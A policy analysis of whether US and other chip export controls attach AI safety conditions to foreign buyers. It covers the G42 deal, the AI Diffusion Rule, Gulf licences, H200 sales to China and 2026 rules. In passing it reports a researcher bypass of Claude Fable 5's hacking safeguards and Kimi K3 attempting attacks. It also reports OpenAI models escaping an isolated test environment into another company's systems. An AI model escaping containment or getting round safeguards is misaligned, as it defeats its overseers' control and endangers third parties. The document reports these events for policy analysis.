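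The agreement seems to carry a serious penalty. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in May 2024 that Microsoft could impose financial penalties on G42 and enforce them through arbitration in London, without relying on Emirati courts. But Microsoft would have to bring the case, and it has less reason than a government to penalise G42 for anything short of a serious breach, because it owns part of the company and Smith sits on the board.

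G42 made clearer safety promises outside its chip licences. In May 2024 it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary pledge by 16 companies at a summit in Seoul. In February 2025 it published a policy for testing whether its models could help with biological weapons or cyber attacks. An exporting government could have made that policy a term of a chip licence, but no public account of G42's licences mentions it.

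### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, came out a week before President Biden left office. It required a licence for advanced chips going anywhere in the world, with exceptions that depended on the destination.

| Destination | Main terms |
| --- | --- |
| 18 allies, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan | Local companies needed no licence if they certified that they would not pass the chips on or rent out enough computing power for outsiders to train a frontier model |
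| Most other countries | BIS would normally approve licences for up to about 50,000 H100s per country in total until 2027, or twice as many if the government gave security assurances |
| China and other arms-embargoed countries, and Macau | BIS would normally refuse |

A company that wanted more chips could apply to become a "validated end user" under a programme for trusted data-centre operators that BIS had started in October 2024. Approved companies from outside the allied group could have installed about 40,000 H100s in any one country in early 2025 and about 320,000 in 2027. BIS chose these limits to keep these companies' clusters roughly 12 months behind the size needed to train the most advanced models.

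Trusted operators had to meet 19 paragraphs of requirements, most of them meant to keep chips from being diverted. An operator had to count its chips twice a year, keep records for five years and admit American auditors. Its server rooms could not have windows, and it needed either round-the-clock guard patrols or an alarm system with a 15-minute response. Staff with unescorted access had to undergo checks for links to foreign governments. Companies from outside the allied group also had to explain how they would prove that chips had stayed in the approved country, for example by timing the chips' replies to nearby servers.

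Some requirements were strategic. An operator had to stop depending on advanced chips and networking equipment from Chinese companies, wherever it planned to use them, and follow American limits on investing in Chinese technology. These terms were close to full-scope because they covered parent companies and subsidiaries as well as the site that received the chips.

The rules on model weights were stricter than ordinary computer security. Operators had to store frontier weights on devices that no other organisation used, and work out how fast data could leave through each connection. If a connection was fast enough to copy the whole model in six months or less, the operator could offer access only through a narrow, carefully reviewed interface. For a one-terabyte model, this restriction applies to any connection that can send more than about 63 kilobytes a second. An independent assessor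 would check the main security standards every year.

This would have made it harder to steal a dangerous model, so it would have served safety as well as security. But it would not have stopped an operator from giving the model away. The last lines of the requirements state that nothing in them prevents "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code".

### How the Diffusion Rule treated training

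The rule came closest to regulating AI development in its limits on training. A trusted operator could not train an unpublished model with 10²⁶ operations or more outside the United States and the 18 allies, or rent chips to a company from elsewhere for such training. It could fine-tune such a model abroad if this added no more than 25 per cent to the operations used in the original training. The rule did not restrict running models for customers.

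BIS also claimed authority over models that foreign companies trained on American chips. If a developer in a non-allied country trained a large enough model on H100s, American export law would apply to the unpublished weights. The rule also covered models trained on other models' outputs. For example, a developer might use 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train a new model, a fifth of them on text written by one unpublished model that had itself taken 7 × 10²⁵ operations to train. The developer would have to add the two figures, and the total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ would put the new model above the limit.

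These terms governed where a company could train a model and who could receive the model, but they did not require the company to test it or make it safe. A developer in France could have trained a model of any size on American chips without showing anyone what it could do.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified the rule partly on safety grounds. It argued that slowing the spread of frontier models would give people time to understand each generation's risks and develop "safety mitigations" before the largest clusters and most advanced weights spread worldwide. In the rule's introduction, BIS also promised large numbers of chips to buyers that met "robust security and safety standards". The requirements set out the security standards in detail but barely covered model safety.

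They contained two partial exceptions. Operators had to follow a National Security Agency guide on deploying AI securely, which recommends testing models for robustness and for weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. Those tests check whether an outsider can subvert the model, so a model that is very good at designing pathogens could still pass them. Operators also had to ensure that nobody used the chips for censorship, unlawful surveillance or other activities that enable human rights abuses. This rule governs how a buyer deploys AI, so it is a safety condition in the broad sense used here, though people who propose safety conditions mostly have other dangers in mind.

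In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. The rule therefore shows that the US government was willing to write detailed conditions on how foreign data centres operate, but not whether buyers would have met them.

### The Gulf agreements of 2025

President Trump preferred to bargain with countries one at a time. Under the Emirati agreement of May 2025, the Emirates would reportedly receive 500,000 chips a year, with about a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies operating in the country. The Emirates promised to bring their national security rules closer to American ones, with strong protections against diversion. They also promised to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those at home. They had already pledged in March to invest $1.4 trillion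 in the American economy over ten years.

Saudi Arabia pledged $600 billion during the same trip and raised the figure to almost $1 trillion in November. Humain, the kingdom's state-owned AI company, planned to buy several hundred thousand Nvidia chips over five years, starting with 18,000. Investment pledges this large cover far more than AI, and governments often count projects they had already planned, so the totals are a poor measure of what buyers gave in return for access to chips.

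The licences came later and covered fewer chips. In September 2025 the Commerce Department approved the export of the equivalent of 60,400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, or about 19,000 H100s, to Microsoft's own data centres in the Emirates. It reportedly granted other early approvals for American companies there only after the Emirates had set out matching investments. In November the department allowed G42 and Humain to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 GB300 chips each, provided they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which it did not publish.

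Even these smaller numbers are large enough to matter for safety. A GB300 can train a model about two and a half times as fast as an H100. At the 40 per cent efficiency assumed earlier, 35,000 GB300s could perform 10²⁶ operations in about a month. By BIS's measure of computing power, that many chips is also more than the Diffusion Rule would have let a trusted company from the Gulf install in one country by the end of 2025. The Trump administration allowed each company a frontier-scale cluster on terms that are not public.

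Saudi Arabia's government also had to give Washington assurances before it could buy advanced chips, according to the Reuters reporters Alper and Nellis.

### H200 sales to China

In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, and that the US government would take 25 per cent of the proceeds. BIS published the conditions in the Federal Register (2026), and they are the most detailed it has published for any current chip sale. BIS previously presumed that it would refuse export applications, but it now decides each one on its merits if the exporter meets the conditions.

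| Condition | Kind |
| --- | --- |
| Chips for China may provide no more than half the computing power of the same product's American sales | Strategic |
| Chinese orders may not delay American ones or take factory capacity that American customers need | Commercial |
| The government collects 25 per cent, through a tariff when the chips pass through the United States | Commercial |
| No military, intelligence or weapons-related buyer may own the chips or use them remotely | Diversion |
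| The buyer screens its customers and secures the building | Diversion |
| The exporter lists remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places | Diversion |
| A cloud company may not pass on models trained on the chips to undisclosed users without permission | Diversion |
| An independent American laboratory tests a sample from each shipment | Diversion |

A separate presidential order imposes the tariff. The laboratory tests check whether the chips are no more powerful than the licence allows, and nobody has to test the AI models that the buyer trains.

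BIS's easier policy covers only chips below 21,000 units of total processing performance, which includes the H200 (about 15,800) and AMD's MI325X (about 20,900). The chips must also be shipped from the United States to users inside China or Macau, so BIS will still normally refuse an application to supply a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia, for example.

The condition on transferring models may affect how Chinese companies release them. If Alibaba trained one of its open-weight Qwen models on licensed H200s, publishing it would in effect transfer the weights to millions of users Alibaba had not disclosed. Read literally, the condition might require Alibaba to ask BIS before publishing. The Federal Register notice has no exemption for publication like the one in the Diffusion Rule, but American export regulations generally don't cover published material, so BIS may not have meant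 the condition to apply. Even if the condition does apply, BIS would be deciding who may have the model, with no duty to consider how dangerous it is.

Few of the chips have arrived. In March 2026 Alper and Nellis reported that American national security requirements were holding up shipments and might persuade China to abandon the purchases. Beijing then became the main obstacle. *Trump and Xi already talked AI guardrails once this year* (Stan, 2026) reports that Washington cleared about ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but that Chinese customs was still blocking the chips in September. An American trade official said in July that very few had been delivered. A company's full allocation could perform 10²⁶ operations in under six weeks, so the Chinese government was giving up a lot of computing power to support Chinese chipmakers, as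 it had with the weaker H20.

The stalled sales are weak evidence of how buyers respond to conditions, because Beijing might have blocked the chips even without conditions. The two governments did keep AI safety separate from chip sales. According to Stan, Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed shared safety standards in Beijing in May 2026 without reaching an agreement, and the US trade representative said that export controls on chips did not come up.

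### The draft rule of March 2026

The Commerce Department considered turning its Gulf bargains into general rules. A draft that journalists saw in early March 2026 would have asked for more as the number of chips rose. Alper and Nellis describe these steps:

| Size of installation | Terms in the draft |
| --- | --- |
| Under 1,000 chips | Possible exemption from a licence if the exporter monitored the chips and the buyer used software that prevented them from being linked into a cluster |
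| Up to 100,000 | Assurances from the buyer's government |
| Up to 200,000 | Possible visits by American export control officials as well |
| 200,000 or more | Investment in American AI data centres, or security guarantees |

The Fudan account described earlier differs slightly on these steps, perhaps because the draft was still changing.

The software condition for small buyers is the most interesting for safety. A thousand GB300s working together could perform 10²⁵ operations in about four months, but they would be of little use for training a large model if they could not exchange data quickly. The condition would therefore have restricted what a buyer could train, although its purpose was probably to make small shipments useless to smugglers. It would not have applied to purchases large enough to make frontier training easy. Those buyers could have linked their chips freely if their governments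 gave assurances, and reports of the draft don't mention any requirement to test models.

The investment requirement was a commercial condition, and it was demanding for allies. The Diffusion Rule had let companies in close allied countries buy without a licence, but the draft would have applied everywhere except in countries already blacklisted. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official, told Reuters that the draft could help stop diversion, but that its worldwide reach suggested the administration that drafted it wanted leverage over allies. The Commerce Department said it was discussing how to formalise the approach it had taken in the Gulf.

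The government withdrew the draft on 13 March, and no later rule has reintroduced the four steps. The Commerce Department has continued to make separate agreements with governments, such as one with Qatar in November 2026. Its American AI Exports Program sets terms for sellers but few for buyers.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

BIS's next major rule dealt with the narrower problem of Chinese companies renting American chips in other countries. BIS credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it. The licence requirement described earlier applies to data centres anywhere in the world once they supply companies from arms-embargoed countries or Macau with a combined total of more than 12 million units of total processing performance. BIS decides licence applications under this rule case by case.

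To calculate a chip's score, BIS multiplies its speed in trillions of operations a second by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. If the chip can handle several lengths, the highest score counts. The limit works out roughly as follows, using Nvidia's published speeds:

| Chip | Calculation | Score | Chips needed to reach 12 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100 or H200 | 1,979 × 8 | 15,832 | 758 |
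| B200 | 4,500 × 8 | 36,000 | 333 |
| GB300 | 15,000 × 4 | 60,000 | 200 |

Two hundred GB300s fill fewer than three of the 72-chip racks in which Nvidia sells them. The limit is also tighter for training on newer chips, because their scores have risen more than their training speed. A GB300 scores nearly four times as high as an H100 but trains only about two and a half times as fast. Its score is so high because it is very fast with 4-bit numbers, which companies mostly use to run finished models.

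The limit is low compared with the computing power used in frontier training. 758 H100s would take slightly more than a year to perform 10²⁵ operations. A Chinese developer could still rent 700 H100s from each of 20 unrelated operators, and none of the operators would need a licence under this provision if they had no other such customers. Training one large model across 20 separate sites would be slow and awkward, but the developer could use the sites to run experiments or serve its own customers.

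The rule's second part is the licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The commerce secretary can add countries after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. A third part requires chip factories to presume that certain advanced chips are controlled AI chips, and BIS has reduced the ways designers from some countries can prove otherwise.

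The rule also formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, but Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept the provision that applies American export law to AI chips made abroad, whatever their destination. The government can therefore require licences for more countries without first extending its legal reach, and could later attach new conditions to those licences. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027.

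All three parts serve to prevent diversion. If two customers each rented 10,000 H100s from the same data centre in Norway to train the same model, the operator would need a licence for a customer with a parent company in Shanghai but not, under this provision, for one with a parent in Stockholm, however dangerous the model was. The exemption for commercial recommender systems depends on what a Chinese customer uses the chips for, but BIS justifies it on the grounds that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security.

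### Whether any binding term governs how buyers develop AI

No published chip rule now in force requires a foreign buyer to test a model for dangerous capabilities or to admit outside evaluators. The November rule limits which companies can train on rented American chips, and the repealed Diffusion Rule would have limited where they could do it. The H200 conditions limit who some Chinese companies can pass a model to, but a developer could satisfy them without taking any precautions in training.

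The security standards of January 2025 came closest to a safety condition in their detail. Inspectors checking how a company stored frontier model weights would already have had access to the buildings and staff needed to check safety testing, and BIS could have added a duty to test models to the same document. This was harder for companies from allied countries, because the rule barred BIS from demanding anything beyond the listed requirements when it first approved them. For other companies, BIS could still add requirements based on the risks of the location.

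The G42 agreement came closest in its wording to a safety condition, and it may contain a real one. But it is a weak precedent while its text is private. A company can make a vague promise sound firm in an announcement, and the parties can change a private agreement or stop applying it without telling anyone. Other buyers also cannot learn from it what Washington would accept.

Chip licences pose a similar problem because American law usually keeps the details of licence applications confidential, although the leaders of the relevant congressional committees can ask to see them. BIS could have required G42 or Humain to test their models in November 2025 without mentioning it in public, so the announcements alone don't show that no such condition exists.

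The Gulf licences probably have no substantial safety condition, though the evidence is indirect. In its March draft, the Commerce Department was trying to turn the Gulf approach into a general rule, and the reported terms were about security, monitoring and investment. If the Gulf licences had contained important safety conditions, some trace of them would probably have appeared in that draft. The administration's published rules for China and for remote access don't contain such conditions either. A congressional committee could settle the question by requesting the licences.

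The table sorts the main terms by purpose. "None known" means that the full text is secret.

| Measure | Diversion | Safety | Commercial | Strategic | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft–G42 assurances, April 2024 | Limits on Chinese use of Microsoft's technology | Promise of responsible AI, with unknown content | None known | Removal of Huawei equipment | No announced end; text unpublished |
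| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Limits on chip numbers, site security, audits, staff checks | Ban on uses that enable human rights abuses; security testing of models | None | Frontier training kept in the United States and allied countries; no reliance on advanced Chinese chips | Never enforced; mostly repealed |
| UAE and Saudi agreements and licences, 2025 | Government assurances, security and reporting duties | None known | Investment in the United States | Removal of Huawei equipment in the UAE | Licences granted; terms unpublished |
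| H200 sales to China, January 2026 | Customer checks, lists of remote users, limits on passing on models, chip tests | None | 25 per cent tariff; priority for American customers | Sales to China limited to half of American sales | In force; very few deliveries reported |
| Draft worldwide rule, March 2026 | Monitoring, software against clustering, site visits, government assurances | None reported | Investment in American data centres | None reported | Withdrawn |
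| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Licences for large-scale supply to Chinese and similar customers, and for five more countries | None | Easier terms for American-owned companies | None | In force; open for comment |

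## Whether exporting governments will ask for safety

Current American chip rules do not treat an approved company in Abu Dhabi or Kuala Lumpur as a danger in itself. A government has little reason to add safety conditions unless it thinks a friendly buyer could build something that hurts people in the exporting country, even while keeping every promise about where its chips are and who uses them.

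### What holds the United States back

An exporter that sets a safety condition alone bears most of the cost but gets only part of the benefit. In an invented example, a condition prevents $40 billion of expected harm a year worldwide, a quarter of it in the United States, but costs American chip companies $15 billion a year in profits. The world would gain $25 billion, but the United States would lose $5 billion. If the chip-exporting countries acted together and would otherwise have suffered half of the harm, they would gain $5 billion at the same cost. The cost would probably fall too, since buyers would have fewer alternatives. The nuclear suppliers wanted common guidelines for much the same reason.

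President Trump has also resisted AI rules at home. Before he met President Xi Jinping in September 2026, he wrote that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) took as a sign that he still opposed guardrails. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Washington has also asked the G20 not to govern AI, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). A full-scope safety condition would be awkward for the administration, which would have to tell Malaysia to regulate its AI companies after asking the G20 not to govern AI.

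Buyers would point out that American developers face no such duty under federal policy. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary way for developers to work with the government on releasing frontier models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Nuclear suppliers faced a similar problem when members that had not accepted the Additional Protocol could block a rule requiring it. The US government can set its own licence terms without a vote by other countries, so the mismatch would embarrass it and make bargaining harder but would not prevent it from imposing the requirement.

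A more practical obstacle is that BIS licensing officers assess buyers rather than models, though the Commerce Department also has people who test models. On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute published an assessment of its hacking ability a week later. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. It scored 32 per cent on a test of writing working attacks on a web browser's code, against 24 per cent for the best earlier open-weight model. It broke all the way through a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven.

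Within a week, government evaluators can therefore produce the findings about a foreign model that a safety condition would need. But BIS has no published procedure for using such findings in chip licence decisions. Creating one would take more staff and an agreement between two parts of the same department, which is much less work than founding an international inspectorate. CAISI would still have to decide what score is bad enough to stop a sale.

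### What Congress wants from chip controls

Support for chip controls has grown in Congress, but the main bills pursue other aims. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, describes four of them:

| Proposal | Aim |
| --- | --- |
| Extend export controls to remote use of chips (passed by the House) | Stop Chinese companies from renting what they cannot buy |
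| Let Congress review licences for selling advanced AI chips to China | Keep the best chips from China |
| Have the Commerce Department track exported chips | Stop diversion |
| Compel allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on sales to Chinese chipmakers | Slow China's chip industry |

None of the four covers what a buyer does to make its models safe, and neither does the Chip Security Act in the versions discussed so far. A legislator who votes for chip tracking may care about AI safety, but the vote is evidence only of concern about China.

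Public concern also affects chip exports only indirectly, if at all. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey in which American opposition to local data centres rose 12 points in four months, among supporters of both parties. But someone who doesn't want a data centre nearby has no obvious reason to care about the licence terms for one in Riyadh. Opposition at home could also push more construction abroad, which would make export licence terms matter more.

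Public concern is more likely to lead to safety conditions through domestic law. If Congress required American developers to test frontier models before release, the government would have an official standard to copy into chip licences. American companies might then want foreign competitors to meet it, since they would already be paying for the tests. That would reverse AI developers' usual position on export conditions, though Nvidia would still prefer to sell chips without them.

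### The licence order on two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the US government made access to two American AI models depend on how safe they were, and it was the seller that had to improve them.

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and a more specialised relative, Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 had safeguards meant to prevent its use for certain kinds of hacking. According to Anthropic's statement, summarised in MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), the government learned of a report in which Amazon researchers had found a way round those safeguards. Mayer Brown says the method reportedly gave unrestricted ability to find unknown software flaws and write code that exploits them.

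On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed an "is-informed" letter, a notice that a single company needs a licence for something other companies may do without one. The requirement covered every foreign person, even Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, so Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position.

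The department then retreated in steps:

- On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own from the licence requirement for Mythos 5.
- On 30 June a third letter stated that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes it.
- On 1 July Fable 5 returned worldwide, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). MLex reports that the release of Mythos 5 was for organisations in the United States.

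The legal restriction ended completely after 18 days, although the stronger model remained available only to a limited group of users. Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* says the government acted after Anthropic added more safeguards. In practice, Anthropic gave better safeguards in exchange for permission to export.

The letter itself gave a different reason. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Lutnick feared military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models. One of the two legal grounds was a regulation about that danger, and the other lets the department set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls it odd that an order resting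 partly on a rule for a few named countries should cover every foreign national, and notes that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Mayer Brown thinks the worry about foreign intelligence services had a factual basis but calls a worldwide licence requirement on those grounds unprecedented. An American customer with staff in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers.

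A safety condition on chips would differ in several ways:

| | Order of June 2026 | Safety condition on chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who has to improve a model | The American seller | The foreign buyer |
| What the government withholds | Access to a finished model | Chips, mostly future ones |
| How soon it hurts | The same day | Over months or years |
| What the company must show | Better safeguards against hacking; no published criteria | Whatever tests the exporter writes down |

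The order is good evidence that the administration sets aside its dislike of AI rules when a model looks useful to hackers. It also suggests how a safety condition on chips could begin. BIS can send Nvidia the same kind of letter, as the government did for the H20 chip in April 2025. If a developer in the Gulf released a model with the same weakness as Fable 5 and refused to fix it, BIS could tell Nvidia that further shipments to that developer needed a licence, then withhold the licence until the safeguards improved. The legal case would be easier in one respect, because nobody disputes that shipping chips abroad is an export, while lawyers do dispute whether letting someone use a model over the internet is one.

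But that would be a response to one model, and a condition of supply has to be set before the sale. Companies could learn little from the June order about what the government would accept next time. The order may still have started a practice. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at first because the government asked. Mayer Brown quotes a developer's hope for "a repeatable process for future model releases". If the government writes that process down, it will have to specify which tests count, and a chip licence could refer to the same tests.

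### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting serious incidents. The White House said that both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", but China's official English text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), kept the word "AI". A more serious problem, which Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, was that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel or what the warnings would contain.

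On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and Chinese governments to use their talks to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the news aggregator BigGo Finance, reports a wider agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety but gives no details. The military commitment is therefore the only result with clear content, and it would not require any company to test a model.

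No public account of these meetings describes either side proposing to exchange chips for safety commitments. Washington tightened its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the disputes that remained afterwards. G42's promise of responsible AI, whose text is secret, is still the closest thing to such a bargain anywhere.

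Washington and Beijing each have a reason to keep chip exports and AI safety separate. Bessent argues that the American lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyber attacks. An official who believes that will not want to give up part of the lead for promises that are hard to check. Beijing does not seem eager for the chips on offer, and Bessent spoke of "a paucity of orders" for the H200. Xi sounded more open to limits on AI than Trump did in September, saying that it should always stay under human control. But China objects to American chip controls in principle, and accepting safety terms in exchange for chips would concede that Washington may set such terms.

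The dialogue could help more by producing a common test. If American and Chinese officials both approved the test, buyers would find it hard to dismiss as a tool of either country. China could also more easily attach the same test to Huawei's exports, though neither government has proposed this.

### Other governments that could set terms

America's allies have narrower powers over exports than Washington does. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* finds that, as of early 2025, none of them had a meaningful equivalent of the foreign direct product rule, which lets Washington control chips made abroad with American technology.

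| Government | Main product | Power it could use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Netherlands | Chipmaking machines | Article 9 of the EU's export regulation, which lets member states control extra goods for public security or human rights |
| Japan | Chipmaking machines and materials | A foreign trade law of 1949, which it used in 2023 to control 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment |
| South Korea | Fast memory for AI chips | Its own control lists, and limited powers over named buyers |
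| Taiwan | The most advanced finished chips | Its own control lists, limited powers over named buyers, and some controls that cover all of China |
| European Union | Few AI chips | Cannot itself require member states to control chip exports |

The Dutch power might cover AI safety, since a government could plausibly argue that an untested model able to help terrorists is a matter of public security. The Netherlands already used the same article as the basis for its controls on chipmaking machines in June 2023. But ASML sells its machines to chip factories, which are several contracts away from any AI developer. A Dutch safety condition would have to pass through all those contracts, and without a rule like the American one, Dutch law would give the Netherlands little control over a chip made in Taiwan.

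Taiwan is better placed, since the chips themselves leave from its ports. CSIS found that the allies' controls on how a buyer uses unlisted goods covered only weapons of mass destruction and military uses, with a possible exception for the European Union. A Taiwanese test for help with biological weapons might fit within that limit, but a test for whether people could lose control of a model would probably need a new law. Taiwan also depends on American protection and customers, so it is unlikely to demand more of Nvidia's buyers than Washington does.

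Unlike the United States, the European Union already requires frontier developers to assess their models, so it would be asking buyers for nothing new. But it has no chips to withhold. A joint condition would combine European tests with American export licences, but the US administration would have to adopt foreign rules of a kind it has not been willing to write itself.

Governments could also use the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 states agree on lists of military and dual-use goods. Its founding document says that it will not be "directed against any state or group of states", which is a problem for controls on China but not for a safety test that every buyer has to pass. However, adding an item requires the consent of every member, including Russia, and can take up to three years, by which time Nvidia would be selling a different generation of chips.

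China has broader export-control powers than any of the American allies. CSIS describes a 2020 law that lets Beijing require a licence for almost any export whose use might endanger China's security or interests. On 16 October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would cover the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not access through websites and apps or technology that is already public. The ministry gave preventing misuse as one aim, which is closer to safety than the aims of most American chip rules, but the draft would restrict what may leave China without requiring foreign buyers to test anything. The exemption for public technology also leaves out China's most widely used AI exports, the open-weight models that give it much of its influence.

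Buyers have noticed that both large suppliers can cut them off. Woodward and Rogoyski recall that the United States kept the ability to deny its satellite navigation signal in a crisis, and that Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. After the June order, France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. An exporter that imposed safety terms as suddenly as Washington issued that order would give friendly countries another reason to build their own chips.

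### What kind of shock would lead to safety terms

The two main steps in nuclear supply rules each followed a shock, but the second came much faster. After India's 1974 test, the suppliers took nearly four years to publish their first common guidelines. After inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret programme in 1991, they adopted the full-scope rule within about a year, because most governments already had a version of it in national policy.

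AI export policy showed the same pattern in November 2026. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over ties to a Chinese businesswoman who had led Megaspeed, and within days BIS issued its rule on remote access. The rule is 132 pages long, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). Officials can't have written all of it in those few days, and the House had already passed a bill on the same subject. The scandal probably affected the rule's timing more than its content. Trump suggested that Lutnick may have held back restrictions connected with Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China.

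No government is known to have a safety condition for chip sales already drafted. The EU's code could supply much of the wording, but governments would still have to decide which buyers the condition covers, who runs the tests and what happens after a failure. If a disaster came before they did, officials would probably use the text they had, which at the moment means more diversion controls.

Whether a disaster leads exporting governments to ask for safety also depends on the kind of disaster, because people tend to fix the fault that they think caused it. The AI incidents of 2026 have mostly involved American companies. In July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models, running with reduced safeguards, had escaped a test environment that the company believed was isolated and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the people who removed the safeguards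 and failed to contain the models. CyberScoop reports that California has sued OpenAI over its agents' hacking that summer. A condition on foreign chip buyers would not have prevented these incidents.

| Imagined event | Fault people would see | Likely response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A Chinese developer trains a dangerous model on smuggled chips | The chips got through | Stricter tracking and more licences |
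| An American company loses control of a model | The company was careless | Rules or lawsuits at home, limits on access to its models |
| An approved foreign buyer keeps all its promises, and its untested model helps someone attack a city's water supply | The promises did not cover the danger | A safety condition |

Only the last of these resembles the discovery in Iraq, after which governments could no longer believe the existing terms were enough. Such an event is perhaps less likely than the others, since the largest developers are American and Chinese, but it becomes more likely as Gulf and Asian companies build clusters big enough for frontier training.

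A near miss might be enough to make an exporting government ask for safety commitments. Washington acted on the bypass that Amazon's researchers found in Fable 5, even though it is not known to have hurt anyone. If CAISI found a similar weakness in a model that a licensed buyer had trained on American chips, officials would have evidence, a recent precedent and a shipment they could withhold.

### Signs of a change of course

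For now, a general safety condition on American chip exports looks unlikely. A narrow requirement in one large licence, probably about hacking or biological weapons, is easier to imagine, because the administration could describe it as national security and would not have to regulate anyone at home. It might also stay secret. These events would be evidence that policy had changed:

| Event | What it would mean |
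| --- | --- |
| BIS publishes a licence condition that names a test for dangerous capabilities | A safety condition in the full sense |
| A congressional committee finds such a test in the Gulf licences | The policy already existed, at least for some buyers |
| BIS starts sending large licence applications to CAISI | Model safety has become part of the decision |
| Congress requires American developers to test frontier models | Buyers lose their best objection, though chip terms may stay as they are |
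| The United States and China publish a shared test | Exporters have a standard they could adopt |
| Taiwan or another chip exporter adopts the same safety terms as Washington | A buyer can no longer avoid them by changing supplier within the alliance |

Location checks, longer blacklists and licence requirements for more countries would not count as progress towards safety conditions, because they all deal with diversion. Another order like the one in June would not count either, because it would show again that Washington regulates American models in an emergency.

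The first chances for a change come soon. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami. While the November chip rule is open for comment, anyone may also propose that large foreign data centres report model test results along with their customer lists. BIS doesn't have to accept such a proposal, but if it publishes a final rule, it would normally respond to the main comments. Its answer to this proposal would be the clearest statement so far of whether it considers model safety part of its job.
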